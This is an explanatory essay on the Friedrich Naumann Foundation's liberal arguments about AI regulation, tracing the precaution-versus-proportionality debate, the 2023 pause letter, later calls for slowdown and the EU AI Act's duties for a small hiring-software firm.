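# The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's liberal case against heavy-handed AI regulation

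## The foundation and its argument for limited AI rules

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom is a German institution for liberal political education, research and policy advice. Theodor Heuss, the first president of the Federal Republic, founded it in 1958, and it is active in more than 60 countries. It is liberal in the European sense, supporting free markets and limited government as well as civil rights. In its publications on artificial intelligence, its staff argue that Europe has passed enough digital law and should experiment more, but they also call for firm limits on surveillance by both autocratic and democratic governments.

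### A party-affiliated foundation

German parties have foundations that are close to them but legally separate. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation is close to the Free Democratic Party (FDP), the country's liberal party, as the Konrad Adenauer Foundation is to the Christian Democrats and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation is to the Social Democrats. The Naumann Foundation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, summarises a joint declaration in which six such foundations list their tasks as political education, research and advice, scholarships, cultural work and development aid. Campaigning for a party is not among them, and a notice in the foundation's 2024 annual report forbids parties to use the report as election advertising.

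The Friedrich Naumann Foundation has close ties to the Free Democratic Party (FDP). In the foundation's *Jahresbericht 2024*, managing director Annett Witte calls it the party-affiliated foundation of the Free Democrats. Its trustees that year included the FDP politicians Christian Lindner, the former federal finance minister, and Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the former research minister.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation budgeted for income of €88.3 million in 2025, of which €86.1 million, almost 98 percent, was to come from the federal government. Donations came to €3,000. The foundation's share of federal funding depends partly on the FDP's election results, and in 2025 the party lost all its seats in the Bundestag. According to the foundation's *From Educational Organization to Campaign Platform*, its share of the federal allocation fell from 12.01 to 8.4 percent in January 2026, because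 of that result and because a foundation close to the far-right AfD was to receive money too. The foundation expected to have to save about €25 million a year, more than a quarter of the 2025 budget. It closed its main academy and chose to become a "campaign platform" for liberalism, so some of its newer publications are meant to persuade as much as to inform.

Several parts of the foundation work on AI. The Liberal Institute, its think tank in Germany, has published on AI in schools, according to the list at 4liberty.eu's *Liberales Institut*. The foundation's *Global Innovation Hub* in Taipei covers digital transformation and "innovation for democracy", and recently presented a study of how AI chatbots are used worldwide. The Human Rights Hub in Geneva focuses on AI governance and its effect on democracy and the rule of law, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

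The European Liberal Forum (ELF), the think tank of Europe's liberal party family, is separate from the foundation. The foundation supported ELF's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but the study carries a notice that its views belong to its authors alone. Maartje Schulz, who wrote the introduction to ELF's *Designing Europe's Future* (2025), had also travelled to the United States that year on a study trip with the foundation. Despite these ties, an ELF study or an FDP position paper is not a statement by the foundation. The distinction matters because some of the best-known liberal arguments about AI are much easier to find among the foundation's allies.

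### Precaution and proportionality

Disputes over AI rules often center on two legal ideas. Under the precautionary principle, a risk of serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. Under proportionality, a rule must suit its aim, be no stricter than needed, and have benefits that justify its burdens.

Suppose a company wants to sell a phone app that examines photographs of moles and tells users whether to see a doctor. Some dermatologists suspect that it misses cancers on dark skin, but nobody has tested this. An official who relies on precaution alone can keep the app off the market until the company shows it is safe, because the suspicion is reasonable and a missed melanoma can kill.

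An official who applies proportionality first asks whether a ban would prevent the harm, which it would. The official then asks whether a milder measure would do nearly as well. One might, because the regulator could require the app to send every user with dark skin to a doctor, whatever its result, and make the company pay for the missing study. The ban may also do too much harm, because it would stop the app from prompting some people to see a doctor when they would never have booked an appointment on their own. This official therefore admits the app with conditions, while the other refuses it on the same facts.

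The two ideas do not have to conflict. EU law requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, and the second official might have banned the app too if no milder safeguard had existed. In *Benötigt das Vorsorgeprinzip eine Ergänzung* (2019), the Swiss federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology (EKAH) calls it a misunderstanding that the precautionary principle is hostile to innovation.

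Germany's party-affiliated foundations also differ in the advice they publish. Bikić's *From Principle to Paradigm*, on the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's website, recommends extending precaution for highly automated technologies to prevent or at least reduce damage. The Naumann Foundation leans towards proportionality. Ludwig Theodor Heuss, who chairs its trustees, writes in the 2024 annual report that freedom means better conditions for personal responsibility more than a smaller state. He describes a state that protects people without patronising them.

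### The argument and its premises

The liberal case against heavy AI regulation can be reconstructed like this:

1. Lawmakers cannot foresee how people will use a new technology.
2. When a rule keeps people from a benefit, the loss counts as a harm.
3. The cost of complying with rules favours large firms over small ones.
4. States can use AI to threaten liberty.

Therefore the law should target particular uses of AI, use the mildest rule that works, leave room for trial and error, and bind governments as well as companies.

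The Friedrich Naumann Foundation supports these premises unevenly and is most explicit about the state. In its report for 2023, the foundation calls it justified to worry that autocracies will misuse AI, for instance through facial recognition and surveillance in public places. In the same report, Teresa Widlok, who headed the foundation's department for global issues, writes of a "digital authoritarianism" that uses digital systems to watch and repress the population.

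The foundation also objected to a law the European Commission proposed in 2022, known to its critics as "chat control". In the foundation's reading, the law would have amounted to comprehensive checks on all electronic communication. The foundation commissioned a legal opinion from Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law, who derived a right to encryption from the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It cited his work as showing that the proposal would breach both European and German constitutional law.

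The foundation itself also makes the argument about lost benefits, in political terms. In her foreword to the 2023 report, Witte writes that the success of liberal democracies depends on prosperity, and that they risk falling behind in important future technologies. On this view, missing out on a technology weakens democracy as well as the economy. The report's quotations of the year include a complaint that "German Angst" paralyses the country and limits what it can achieve.

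Allied liberals put more weight on what individuals could gain. The FDP parliamentary group's *Chancen künstlicher Intelligenz umfassend nutzen* (2023) lists fairer chances in education, more efficient energy and industry, and farming that feeds more people, while accepting that questions about risks and necessary rules are legitimate. The European Liberal Forum, presenting its 2025 study, complains that fear and regulation have dominated Europe's debate for too long.

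The claim that rules hold Europe back is harder to establish, and a remark in Widlok's essay complicates it. She writes that Europe has responded to recent leaps in technology and business models mainly with regulation because it lacks products of its own. If so, Europe regulates a lot at least partly because it builds little, and removing the rules would not be enough to produce the missing companies.

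The claim about foresight is harder to find in the foundation's texts on AI. Widlok's call for more experiments fits it well. She wants the EU to use "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Preferring trials makes sense if nobody can predict the results, but she does not spell out that reasoning. The Liberal Institute comes closer to the claim in its response to the EU's planned ban on new combustion engines, where it calls for open conditions that favour competition instead of technology bans.

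In *Technologiefreiheit gesetzlich verankern*, the FDP politicians Djir-Sarai and Stark-Watzinger describe a climate policy in which politicians set the goal of climate neutrality and engineers work out the plan, before turning to AI regulation. The FDP parliamentary group's *KI-Verordnung* (2023) argues that a loose legal definition of AI can cover ordinary software that nobody meant to regulate.

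This premise has limits, and the foundation has published evidence of them. In 2023 it published a study of national innovation agencies, public bodies that fund new technology. According to 4liberty.eu's *Does State-Led Innovation Work*, the study softens the usual liberal doubts about the state's ability to produce innovation and supports a limited role for the state. If the state can sometimes recognise a promising technology, it can presumably sometimes recognise a dangerous one too.

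The foundation objects to red tape, but the argument that compliance costs make AI rules favour the biggest companies is hard to find in its texts. A Liberal Institute article criticises the disclosure duties that the EU's sustainability reporting directive puts on companies, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Rethinking Liberalism in an uncertain world*, a summary of work by an international group of experts, stresses innovation in small and medium-sized firms. The FDP parliamentary group's warning about legal uncertainty and collateral damage concerns IT firms of every size.

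Compliance costs plausibly weigh more heavily on small companies. If the paperwork for an AI product cost €200,000, it would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns €2 million, but a negligible share for a company that earns €100 billion. But this holds only for costs that do not grow with the firm, and lawmakers can exempt small companies or give them simpler duties. The unequal burden is therefore a clearer reason for better-designed rules than for fewer rules.

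### Where the foundation wants rules

The foundation supports some digital regulation. In its 2023 annual report, it praises parts of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. It counts the provisions on disinformation, and the duty to set up procedures for hateful content, among the most important new protections for civil rights online. These provisions impose duties on private companies. In Sri Lanka, the foundation's partners helped to draft a data protection act modelled on the EU law that German businesses often cite as a burden.

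Kipker's opinion on encryption shows why a concern for rights can lead to more law. He treats encryption partly as a defence against the state, which may interfere only for weighty reasons. But he also argues that the state has a duty to inform citizens, encrypt the data it collects about them, and legislate where protection is missing.

Elections are the clearest case that involves AI directly. With the German Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, the foundation studied how campaigns around the world use generative AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's report for 2024 describes the use of generative AI for disinformation, targeted manipulation and deepfakes in countries such as India, Mexico and the United States. It concludes that Germany needs political measures, which it does not name, as well as media literacy. The same year the foundation presented a study of 30 cases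 in which AI strengthened democracy, so its worry about elections has not made it alarmed about AI in general.

Widlok opposes the steady addition of new statutes. She thinks the EU has enough digital laws and would gain more from technical standards, which specify in detail how a manufacturer can meet a legal duty. She wants Europe to coordinate those standards with American and British efforts. She welcomes the standards planned under the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, because they give manufacturers legal certainty. Her objection concerns the quantity and precision of law, and it still allows for plenty of rules.

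### The problem of irreversible harm

Trial and error works when people can correct their errors, but critics of the liberal position argue that this may not be possible with AI. The Federation of German Scientists' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles* (2018) groups AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, warns that it could undermine human control, and calls for an active defence. Similar worries motivated the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

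A numerical example shows the force of the objection. Suppose that restricting a technology for one year deprives society of 10 units of benefit, and that by the end of the year researchers will know whether it is dangerous. Without the restriction, there is a 2 percent chance of a harm worth 100 units a year. If the government can end that harm after a year, the expected loss is 2 units, so waiting is better than restricting. If the harm lasts 50 years whatever the government does, the expected loss is 100 units, so restricting is better. The probability and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the better choice depends on whether the government can end the harm.

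Liberals could answer in several ways, though the foundation's texts supply only some of the material. Delay can also do permanent damage. A patient who dies before a treatment arrives gains nothing from its later approval, and Witte's fear of falling behind in key technologies is partly a fear that Europe will not catch up. Liberals could also ask where the 2 percent comes from. Someone can describe a catastrophe for almost any invention, and a state that acted on the description alone would have no limit on what it regulated.

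These replies change the numbers in the example but don't remove the asymmetry. They are also consistent with proportionality, since a harm that lasts 50 years counts for more when an official weighs a rule's benefits against its drawbacks. The main disagreement is over who should carry the burden of proof when nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a 2025 position paper, uses pharmaceuticals and aviation to argue that good regulation is the foundation of innovation. In medicine, the burden usually falls on the manufacturer, and the industry continues to innovate.

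The comparison is limited, however, because a drug trial tests one product for one purpose, while the model behind a chatbot can serve thousands of purposes that its maker never tested. This makes it harder to require proof that a model is safe, and just as hard to wait for proof of danger before acting.

The foundation's own work on surveillance complicates its position further. In 2022 it drafted a model for an "overall surveillance account", a way for the government to evaluate its security laws together. It also objected to chat control while the law was still a draft, long before anyone could have shown abuse. This comes close to applying precaution to the state. A liberal can defend being stricter with the state than with companies, because customers can leave a company but nobody can opt out of the police. That defence is weaker where a private AI system could do damage that its customers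 cannot escape by leaving.

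## The 2023 call to pause AI development

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter because it feared that a private AI system could do damage nobody could escape. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before.

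### The demands

The institute wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute also asked for specialised regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

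The call for a six-month pause also included a stricter and more lasting condition. Under it, developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and they need more confidence when the possible effects are larger. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the precautionary principle permits.

By 5 May 2023, 27,565 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before publication and people added others' names without their consent.

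### The reaction in Germany

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation appears to have published no response to the letter. In the foundation's report for 2023, Teresa Widlok prefers technical standards to new statutes. Her view fits the letter's demand for shared safety protocols, but it leaves open whether developers should stop training while experts write them. The objections below therefore belong to the people who made them, even where they resemble the foundation's general outlook.

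The FDP came closer to the subject in its *WISSING-Interview* (2023), a newspaper interview from 16 April in which digital minister Volker Wissing called a ban "the completely wrong way". He was answering a question about Italy, whose data protection authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, and did not mention the pause letter. He argued that if every European state copied Italy, nobody would develop AI in Europe and Europeans would end up using Chinese and American systems. He also asked for a European legal framework quickly, "before it is too late".

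Few people in German politics showed much interest in a pause. In April, the German lawyer Axel Spies wrote in *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (2023) that no German politician had called for a moratorium and that the public was arguing about narrower matters, such as chatbots in school and university exams. The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung interviewed the institute's president, Max Tegmark, about whether a halt was the right aim for Europe. In May, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI, and its questions to experts such as the law professor Philipp Hacker included one about the letter.

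By autumn 2023, the call for a pause was receiving little attention. Members of the AfD asked the federal government, which then included the FDP, whether it thought a moratorium was suitable and could be enforced worldwide. The government answered neither question. Its reply, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission* (2023), said that it knew of the proposal and that the discussion seemed to have died down. The same document argued that regulation should start mainly with applications of AI, because the risks only arise there. Supporters of a pause hold nearly the opposite view, since they wanted to stop systems before they were trained.

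### Could a pause have worked?

Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), said that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide (TUM, 2023). In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich agreed, citing the huge commercial and strategic interests involved. He also thought it would be hard to define, without distorting competition, what developers would have to stop doing.

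The institute had a reasonable reply about the definition. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. A pause could apply above a threshold that very few developers could reach. Regulators would have to lower the threshold over time, because better training methods produce the same ability with less computation, but it would have been clear enough for six months.

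Enforcement is harder. The institute believed that the leading companies would like a pause and kept going only because of competitive pressure. Whether a pause can hold depends a lot on whether that is true. If two companies each value a joint pause at 3, a race at 2 and stopping alone at 0, the outcome depends on how much they value racing against a rival that has stopped. At 2.5, each company will pause as long as it can verify that the other has paused too. At 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and verification doesn't help unless someone also punishes cheating by more than 1, which no world authority could have done in 2023.

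Signatories responded by citing precedents. In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Nell Watson pointed to treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and acid rain. These treaties show that rival governments can agree to restrain themselves, but treaties usually take years to negotiate, and the institute wanted the pause to begin immediately.

Gasser also considered six months too short to put regulation in place, and Europe's experience supports him. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU institutions were still negotiating it in October 2023. The institute conceded that its wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that companies would use the time to coordinate and that the pause would generate political will. Holger Hoos, a German AI professor who signed the letter, had a more modest aim, for which six months might have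 been enough. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said that the break should help people understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules they needed.

The Dutch research organisation TNO objected in *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023) that a pause seemed to ignore the geopolitical nature of the race. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. The first half of this reply is hard to reconcile with its answer on timing. If good rules take years, either the pause ends before they exist or it lasts long enough for rivals to catch up. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which left both possibilities open.

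For Europe, though, the worry about rivals was partly misplaced. A worldwide pause above the level of GPT-4 would have held back the few leading companies, most of them American, and left European developers free to work below that level. Wissing's warning concerned a ban in Europe alone, which would have had the opposite effect. Hoos saw no contradiction between signing the letter and asking for more European investment. That autumn he and other holders of Humboldt professorships in AI issued recommendations for German AI funding. According to FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government*, he hoped they would help Germany "avoid slipping further behind China and the USA".

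### Would it have been justified?

The libertarian magazine Reason published the objection closest to the liberal argument about foresight. It argued that people learn to use new technologies through trial and error and cannot get them right in one attempt through "preternatural foresight". It said a moratorium would certainly delay the benefits of AI, while the gain in safety was doubtful. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the point about lost benefits by joking that the year was 1440 and the Catholic Church had called for a six-month moratorium on the printing press (cited in Simanowski, *Narrative der Weltbeglückung*, 2023).

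In Germany, the computer scientist Christoph Meinel made a similar point about regulation. Spies quotes him as complaining that Germans like to explore the risks of a technology in theory and then think they can give permanently valid answers. Meinel thought it was too early for such answers and wanted the energy to go into building AI systems first.

The institute would have agreed that nobody could foresee the consequences. According to its letter, not even the creators of the new systems could understand, predict or reliably control them. Reason sees this ignorance as grounds to keep experimenting, while the institute wanted to stop because it thought one of the errors might be permanent.

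The institute weakened its position by demanding protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. As a precedent it cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but these set a much looser standard, under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Most people find the safety risk of a car reasonable, but nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a car will never kill anyone. A liberal who believes in proportionality could accept the OECD's wording and still reject the letter's.

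The institute's best historical example, the halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, also looks more like supervised trial and error than a demand for proof. Scientists paused these experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference of 1975 they banned some of them and wrote rules for doing the others safely. The institute credits this with great later progress in biotechnology. The comparison supports a short halt that ends with conditions for resuming work, though geneticists in 1975 had far less money at stake than AI companies did in 2023.

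Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Gasser said it took attention from questions about AI that deserved it more, and that talk of human-level machines distracts from present problems. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* criticised its links to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a top moral priority. The institute replied that it also took discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power seriously, and that it had supported the AI Act and an American approach that uses lawsuits and enforcement against misleading claims about AI.

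In Germany, at least, there is little sign that the letter drew attention away from other AI issues. Exams and copyright stayed on the agenda, the AI Act negotiations continued, and within seven months the government considered the debate over a moratorium finished.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical text, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015.

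The new demand avoids some of the old objections. It has no six-month limit that could prove too short, and it leaves existing kinds of AI alone. But it requires more foresight than the letter did, since scientists would have to agree on the safety of something nobody has built. Requiring public support raises a separate problem for liberals. They can accept the state restricting an activity because it endangers others, but they usually resist the idea that an inventor needs the majority's approval.

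Some German politicians were by then asking for a moratorium on AI regulation rather than on AI development. In November 2025 Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, wanted to suspend the AI Act so that Europe would not slow itself down, according to the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales' *Mehring fordert Moratorium für den AI Act* (2025).

### When the developers ask for limits

In September 2026 AI companies themselves called for restraint. OpenAI called for binding safety rules for the most capable systems, with independent tests and common criteria for when developers should slow down or stop. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said development had to slow down so that control over AI would not fall behind its capabilities. Around the same time, President Trump dismissed warnings that AI could destroy the world as a "hoax".

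*Wenn die KI-Konzerne nach Regeln rufen*, in the newsletter Think Ordo! (2026), attributes the companies' behaviour to the race between them. One company can test more and take more time, but it can hardly rely on its competitors to do the same. The institute described this problem in 2023, and a binding rule would solve it for every company the rule covers.

In the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, Sebastian Koth, who studies digital markets, discusses the political and economic interests behind the companies' calls to slow AI development. An older suspicion in Germany is that warnings about superhuman AI are advertising for the companies that hope to build it. Axel Fersen responds in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (2026) that companies do sell superintelligence as a product, but that people who treat the warnings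 as marketing are repeating an argument made by those who want to speed up AI development.

Think Ordo! takes the warnings seriously and asks who should write the rules. It belongs to the ordoliberal tradition, a German school of economic thought in which the state sets and enforces the framework for competition and leaves firms to compete within it. On this view, the large providers should not decide the rules that bind them. Letting them do so carries practical as well as constitutional risks. A joint slowdown helps whichever company is ahead keep its lead, and a company that helps to design a safety test can favour one that its own models already pass. The pause letter expressed part of this concern when it said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

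The foundation appears not to have responded to the companies' calls either, although the ordoliberal position would suit its own mix of free markets and firm legal limits. The FDP no longer had any seats in the Bundestag, so it could not take part in the 25 September debate on the opportunities and risks of AI, which freenet.de covers in *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in November that AI must follow human values. He acknowledged that it often develops faster than politicians can act but saw no reason to rush regardless of the consequences, according to freenet.de's *Merz* (2026).

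Two of the objections from 2023 still apply almost unchanged, and Anthropic makes both. Amodei said in Davos that the race with China makes a slowdown very difficult because the two sides could hardly reach an enforceable agreement. According to stol.it's *OpenAI-Rivale Anthropic schlägt Pause im KI-Wettlauf vor*, the company rejects a one-sided pause because it would only change who is in front. The Anthropic Institute, its research arm, adds in a text reproduced in the forum post *KI-Entwicklung pausieren* that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. It wants to work with others on a system to verify that all participants keep to a pause. Such a system would help companies that are willing to stop if their rivals do, but would not persuade a government that considers the danger a hoax.

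The objection about six months has lost most of its force, because OpenAI wants criteria for slowing down rather than a fixed period. The charge of distraction is also weaker, because the warning that control may fall behind now comes from the people building the systems rather than from outsiders speculating about them. Those developers could still be wrong or self-interested.

The argument about foresight still applies, but more narrowly. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could keep experimenting until a test result required them to slow down, which is close to the trial and error that liberals prefer. Regulators would still have to choose the tests and decide which results are bad enough to require a slowdown. Most of the people with the knowledge to advise them work for the companies concerned, so a state that wanted to follow the ordoliberal advice would first have to hire its own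 experts.

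## The EU AI Act

The European Union was already negotiating binding rules for AI when the pause letter appeared. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is the first legal framework for AI. The Act is a good test of the liberal argument because German liberals published detailed demands during the negotiations, and readers can now compare them with the law.

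### How the Act sorts AI

The Act mostly regulates uses of AI, and the rules get stricter as the risk rises. It bans some uses, including social scoring and software that manipulates people into harming themselves. Companies must meet strict requirements to sell high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit checks and law enforcement, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. Makers of some other systems have only transparency duties. Chatbot makers, for instance, must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and makers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. The Act imposes almost no duties on the makers of most other software, such as spam filters.

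General-purpose AI models have their own chapter because they have no single use to classify. Their makers must document them, publish a summary of the training data, respect copyright and give information to companies that build products on them. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) describes a tiered approach based on computing power. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its maker must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute proposed the same yardstick for its pause, and in both cases more efficient training makes it less reliable.

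### A small firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm with 15 employees and yearly revenue of €2 million sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. It exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks, but never systems that profile people, as this one does. The firm's main duties start on the dates below, which reflect the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

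| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as inferring emotions in the workplace | 2 February 2025 |
| Help staff to learn about AI | 2 February 2025; weaker duty since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell applicants if they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark text or images that the product generates | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for products already on sale |
| Find and reduce risks, and check the training data for bias | 2 December 2027 |
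| Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| Give employers instructions and let a person oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 |
| Run a quality management system | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the product's compliance, declare it and register the product | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |

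The firm may be able to avoid the high-risk duties for longer by putting the product on the market before 2 December 2027, since they would then apply only once it significantly changes the design. That gives it a reason to sell early and then leave the design unchanged, even if changing it would make the rankings fairer. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

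Most of these duties pass the first step of the proportionality test because they help protect applicants from unfair treatment. When the firm checks its data, it may discover that the software ranks women lower because managers hired fewer of them in the past. Registration is less useful because it helps regulators find the product but does not itself prevent unfair rankings.

Milder rules might be enough. Rejected applicants can already sue for discrimination, but few can find out how hiring software ranked them. Requiring a published yearly bias test would cost less than the Act's full list of requirements and catch the most obvious problem, though it would miss others, such as software that misreads CVs in an unusual format. The Act is already milder on inspections, since it lets the firm assess its own product without paying an outside body.

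The case for these duties depends mostly on their cost per applicant. If compliance costs €200,000 a year and the software ranks 200,000 applicants, the cost is €1 each, which seems reasonable when a job is at stake. If it ranks 2,000, the cost is €100 each, and the case is much weaker. The main duties are the same either way because the Act classifies the software by its purpose. Relief for small firms does not solve this, since a firm with 15 employees can rank millions of people.

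Maximum fines are much lower for small firms. The cap for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and the lower figure applies to small firms. For the firm in this example, that is €60,000, less than a third of the assumed cost of complying. The firm could save money by ignoring the rules if the authorities could not also take its product off the market.

### What liberals asked for

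The Friedrich Naumann Foundation appears to have published no detailed assessment of the Act. Its clearest comment comes from Teresa Widlok, who welcomed the planned technical standards. She was right about their importance, since delays in writing them became one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

The FDP was much more specific. In January 2023, when the party was part of the federal government, its Bundestag group published its demands in the *Positionspapier der Freien Demokraten im Deutschen Bundestag*. The group welcomed a common European law, which it thought could create legal certainty and make AI easier to trust. But it wanted the law to cover only systems with risks specific to AI, and to let the Commission downgrade uses that turned out to be harmless.

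They also wanted companies to assess most high-risk systems themselves. Start-ups rarely have a legal department, so the group asked the Commission for practical guides well before the rules applied. It wanted sandboxes to give companies more flexibility under data protection law and the AI Act itself, with the results helping lawmakers improve the rules.

The group explicitly made the liberal argument that developers of general-purpose AI cannot anticipate every way people will use it. It still supported realistic duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and wanted developers to share that information with companies that sell products based on their systems. It wanted developers of open-source AI to be liable only for their own part.

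The party later became more critical. *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren*, on liberale.de, presents the FDP's demand that the EU revise the Act because excessive regulation threatens to slow the industry down. The FDP shares some responsibility for the law, though, because it was in government when Germany approved it in 2024. Opposition from Germany, France and Italy had earlier looked capable of stopping the Act, according to Verfassungsblog (2024).

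Svenja Hahn, an FDP Member of the European Parliament and president of the ALDE Party, Europe's liberal party, makes a broader case. In her foreword to the European Liberal Forum's 2025 study, she calls for less red tape, a single market for digital innovation and easier access to capital. She writes that Europe should empower innovators instead of "overburdening them with complex compliance". In the foreword, she does not name any duties in the Act that she would remove.

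The European Liberal Forum's (ELF) publications have become less favourable to the Act. Aristovnik, Ravšelj and Tomaževič, the editors of the 2024 volume, called the Act groundbreaking in their introduction and credited it with balancing innovation and regulation. A year later, Maartje Schulz wrote in the introduction to ELF's next study that the Act had brought a lack of clarity and high reporting burdens, despite admirable intentions. In the same study, Mok argued in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Europe must do more than export regulation.

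The foundation supported the 2024 volume and an earlier one, *Artificial Intelligence for Human-Centric Society* (Tomaževič, Ravšelj and Aristovnik, 2023). The imprint of the 2025 study does not list the foundation as a supporter. Both the 2024 volume and the 2025 study carry a notice that the views are the authors' alone, so neither the praise nor the criticism is the foundation's position.

### Stricter rules for the state

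The FDP wanted more restrictions on surveillance. Its coalition agreement with the Social Democrats and Greens called for European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring by the state. In its 2023 paper, the FDP's Bundestag group urged the government to push harder for both bans and demanded a right to anonymity in public and online.

The final Act only partly meets this demand. It bans the police from identifying people in public in real time, for example by matching live camera images with a database of faces. But national law can allow this when police are searching for missing people, preventing an imminent attack or looking for suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a judge or independent authority. The Act treats facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban it in general.

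Many liberals worry about both government misuse of AI and the effects of regulation on business. In the European Liberal Forum's 2024 volume, Šárka Shoup's chapter "We Do Not Want Big Brother in the EU" covers mass surveillance as well as the cost to businesses. The classical-liberal think tank ECAEF warned that a draft of the Act could stifle innovation and let governments misuse AI. It added that a risk-based approach can create an illusion of safety, because lawmakers classify new systems by past experience.

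Both demands could be explained by the principle that the law should be as strict as the threat to people's rights requires. Live facial recognition affects everyone who walks through a station, while most start-up products threaten nobody's rights. The FDP paper supports this reading, as it opposes high-risk duties for systems that do not threaten fundamental rights, health or product safety.

Software that ranks job applicants is a harder case. It can discriminate, and the usual liberal reply that customers can leave a company is little help to applicants, because the customer is the employer. An applicant can only decide not to apply, and may meet the same software at the next employer. If only the threat to rights mattered, the developer should have strict duties and perhaps an outside inspection, but the FDP would let most such firms assess themselves.

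The FDP's position makes more sense if the choice of rule also depends on whether an independent authority can supervise the organisation. An outside authority can inspect a software firm and order it to stop selling its product. When the police misuse facial recognition, the supervisor is another part of the same state, and the people in the database may never learn that it was searched. Self-assessment followed by inspections can therefore work for companies and fail for the police. This justifies a ban for the police where a company would need only safeguards, but it does not justify leniency toward a private system that does comparable harm.

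### How heavy is the burden?

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Martin Ebers supports the risk-based approach but finds that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. He thinks the Act already gives the authorities enough tools to correct this as they implement it, so he does not conclude that the EU should repeal it. His criticism supports the liberal demand for proportionality better than the claim that Europe needs fewer rules.

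*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop in which companies described the burden in more detail. They reported uncertainty and fear, tight deadlines and a lack of guidance or contact points. They also complained about reporting the same information several times and about definitions that differ between laws. Overlap is a likely problem because the previous Commission also produced new laws on digital competition, online safety and cybersecurity, as Meyers (2025) points out in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

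But the participants generally supported sorting AI by risk. They found the categories hard to apply, since risk depends on context and a company can easily misclassify its product. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect* warns against equating simplification with deregulation, and presents simplification as a way to make the law clearer and strengthen fundamental rights.

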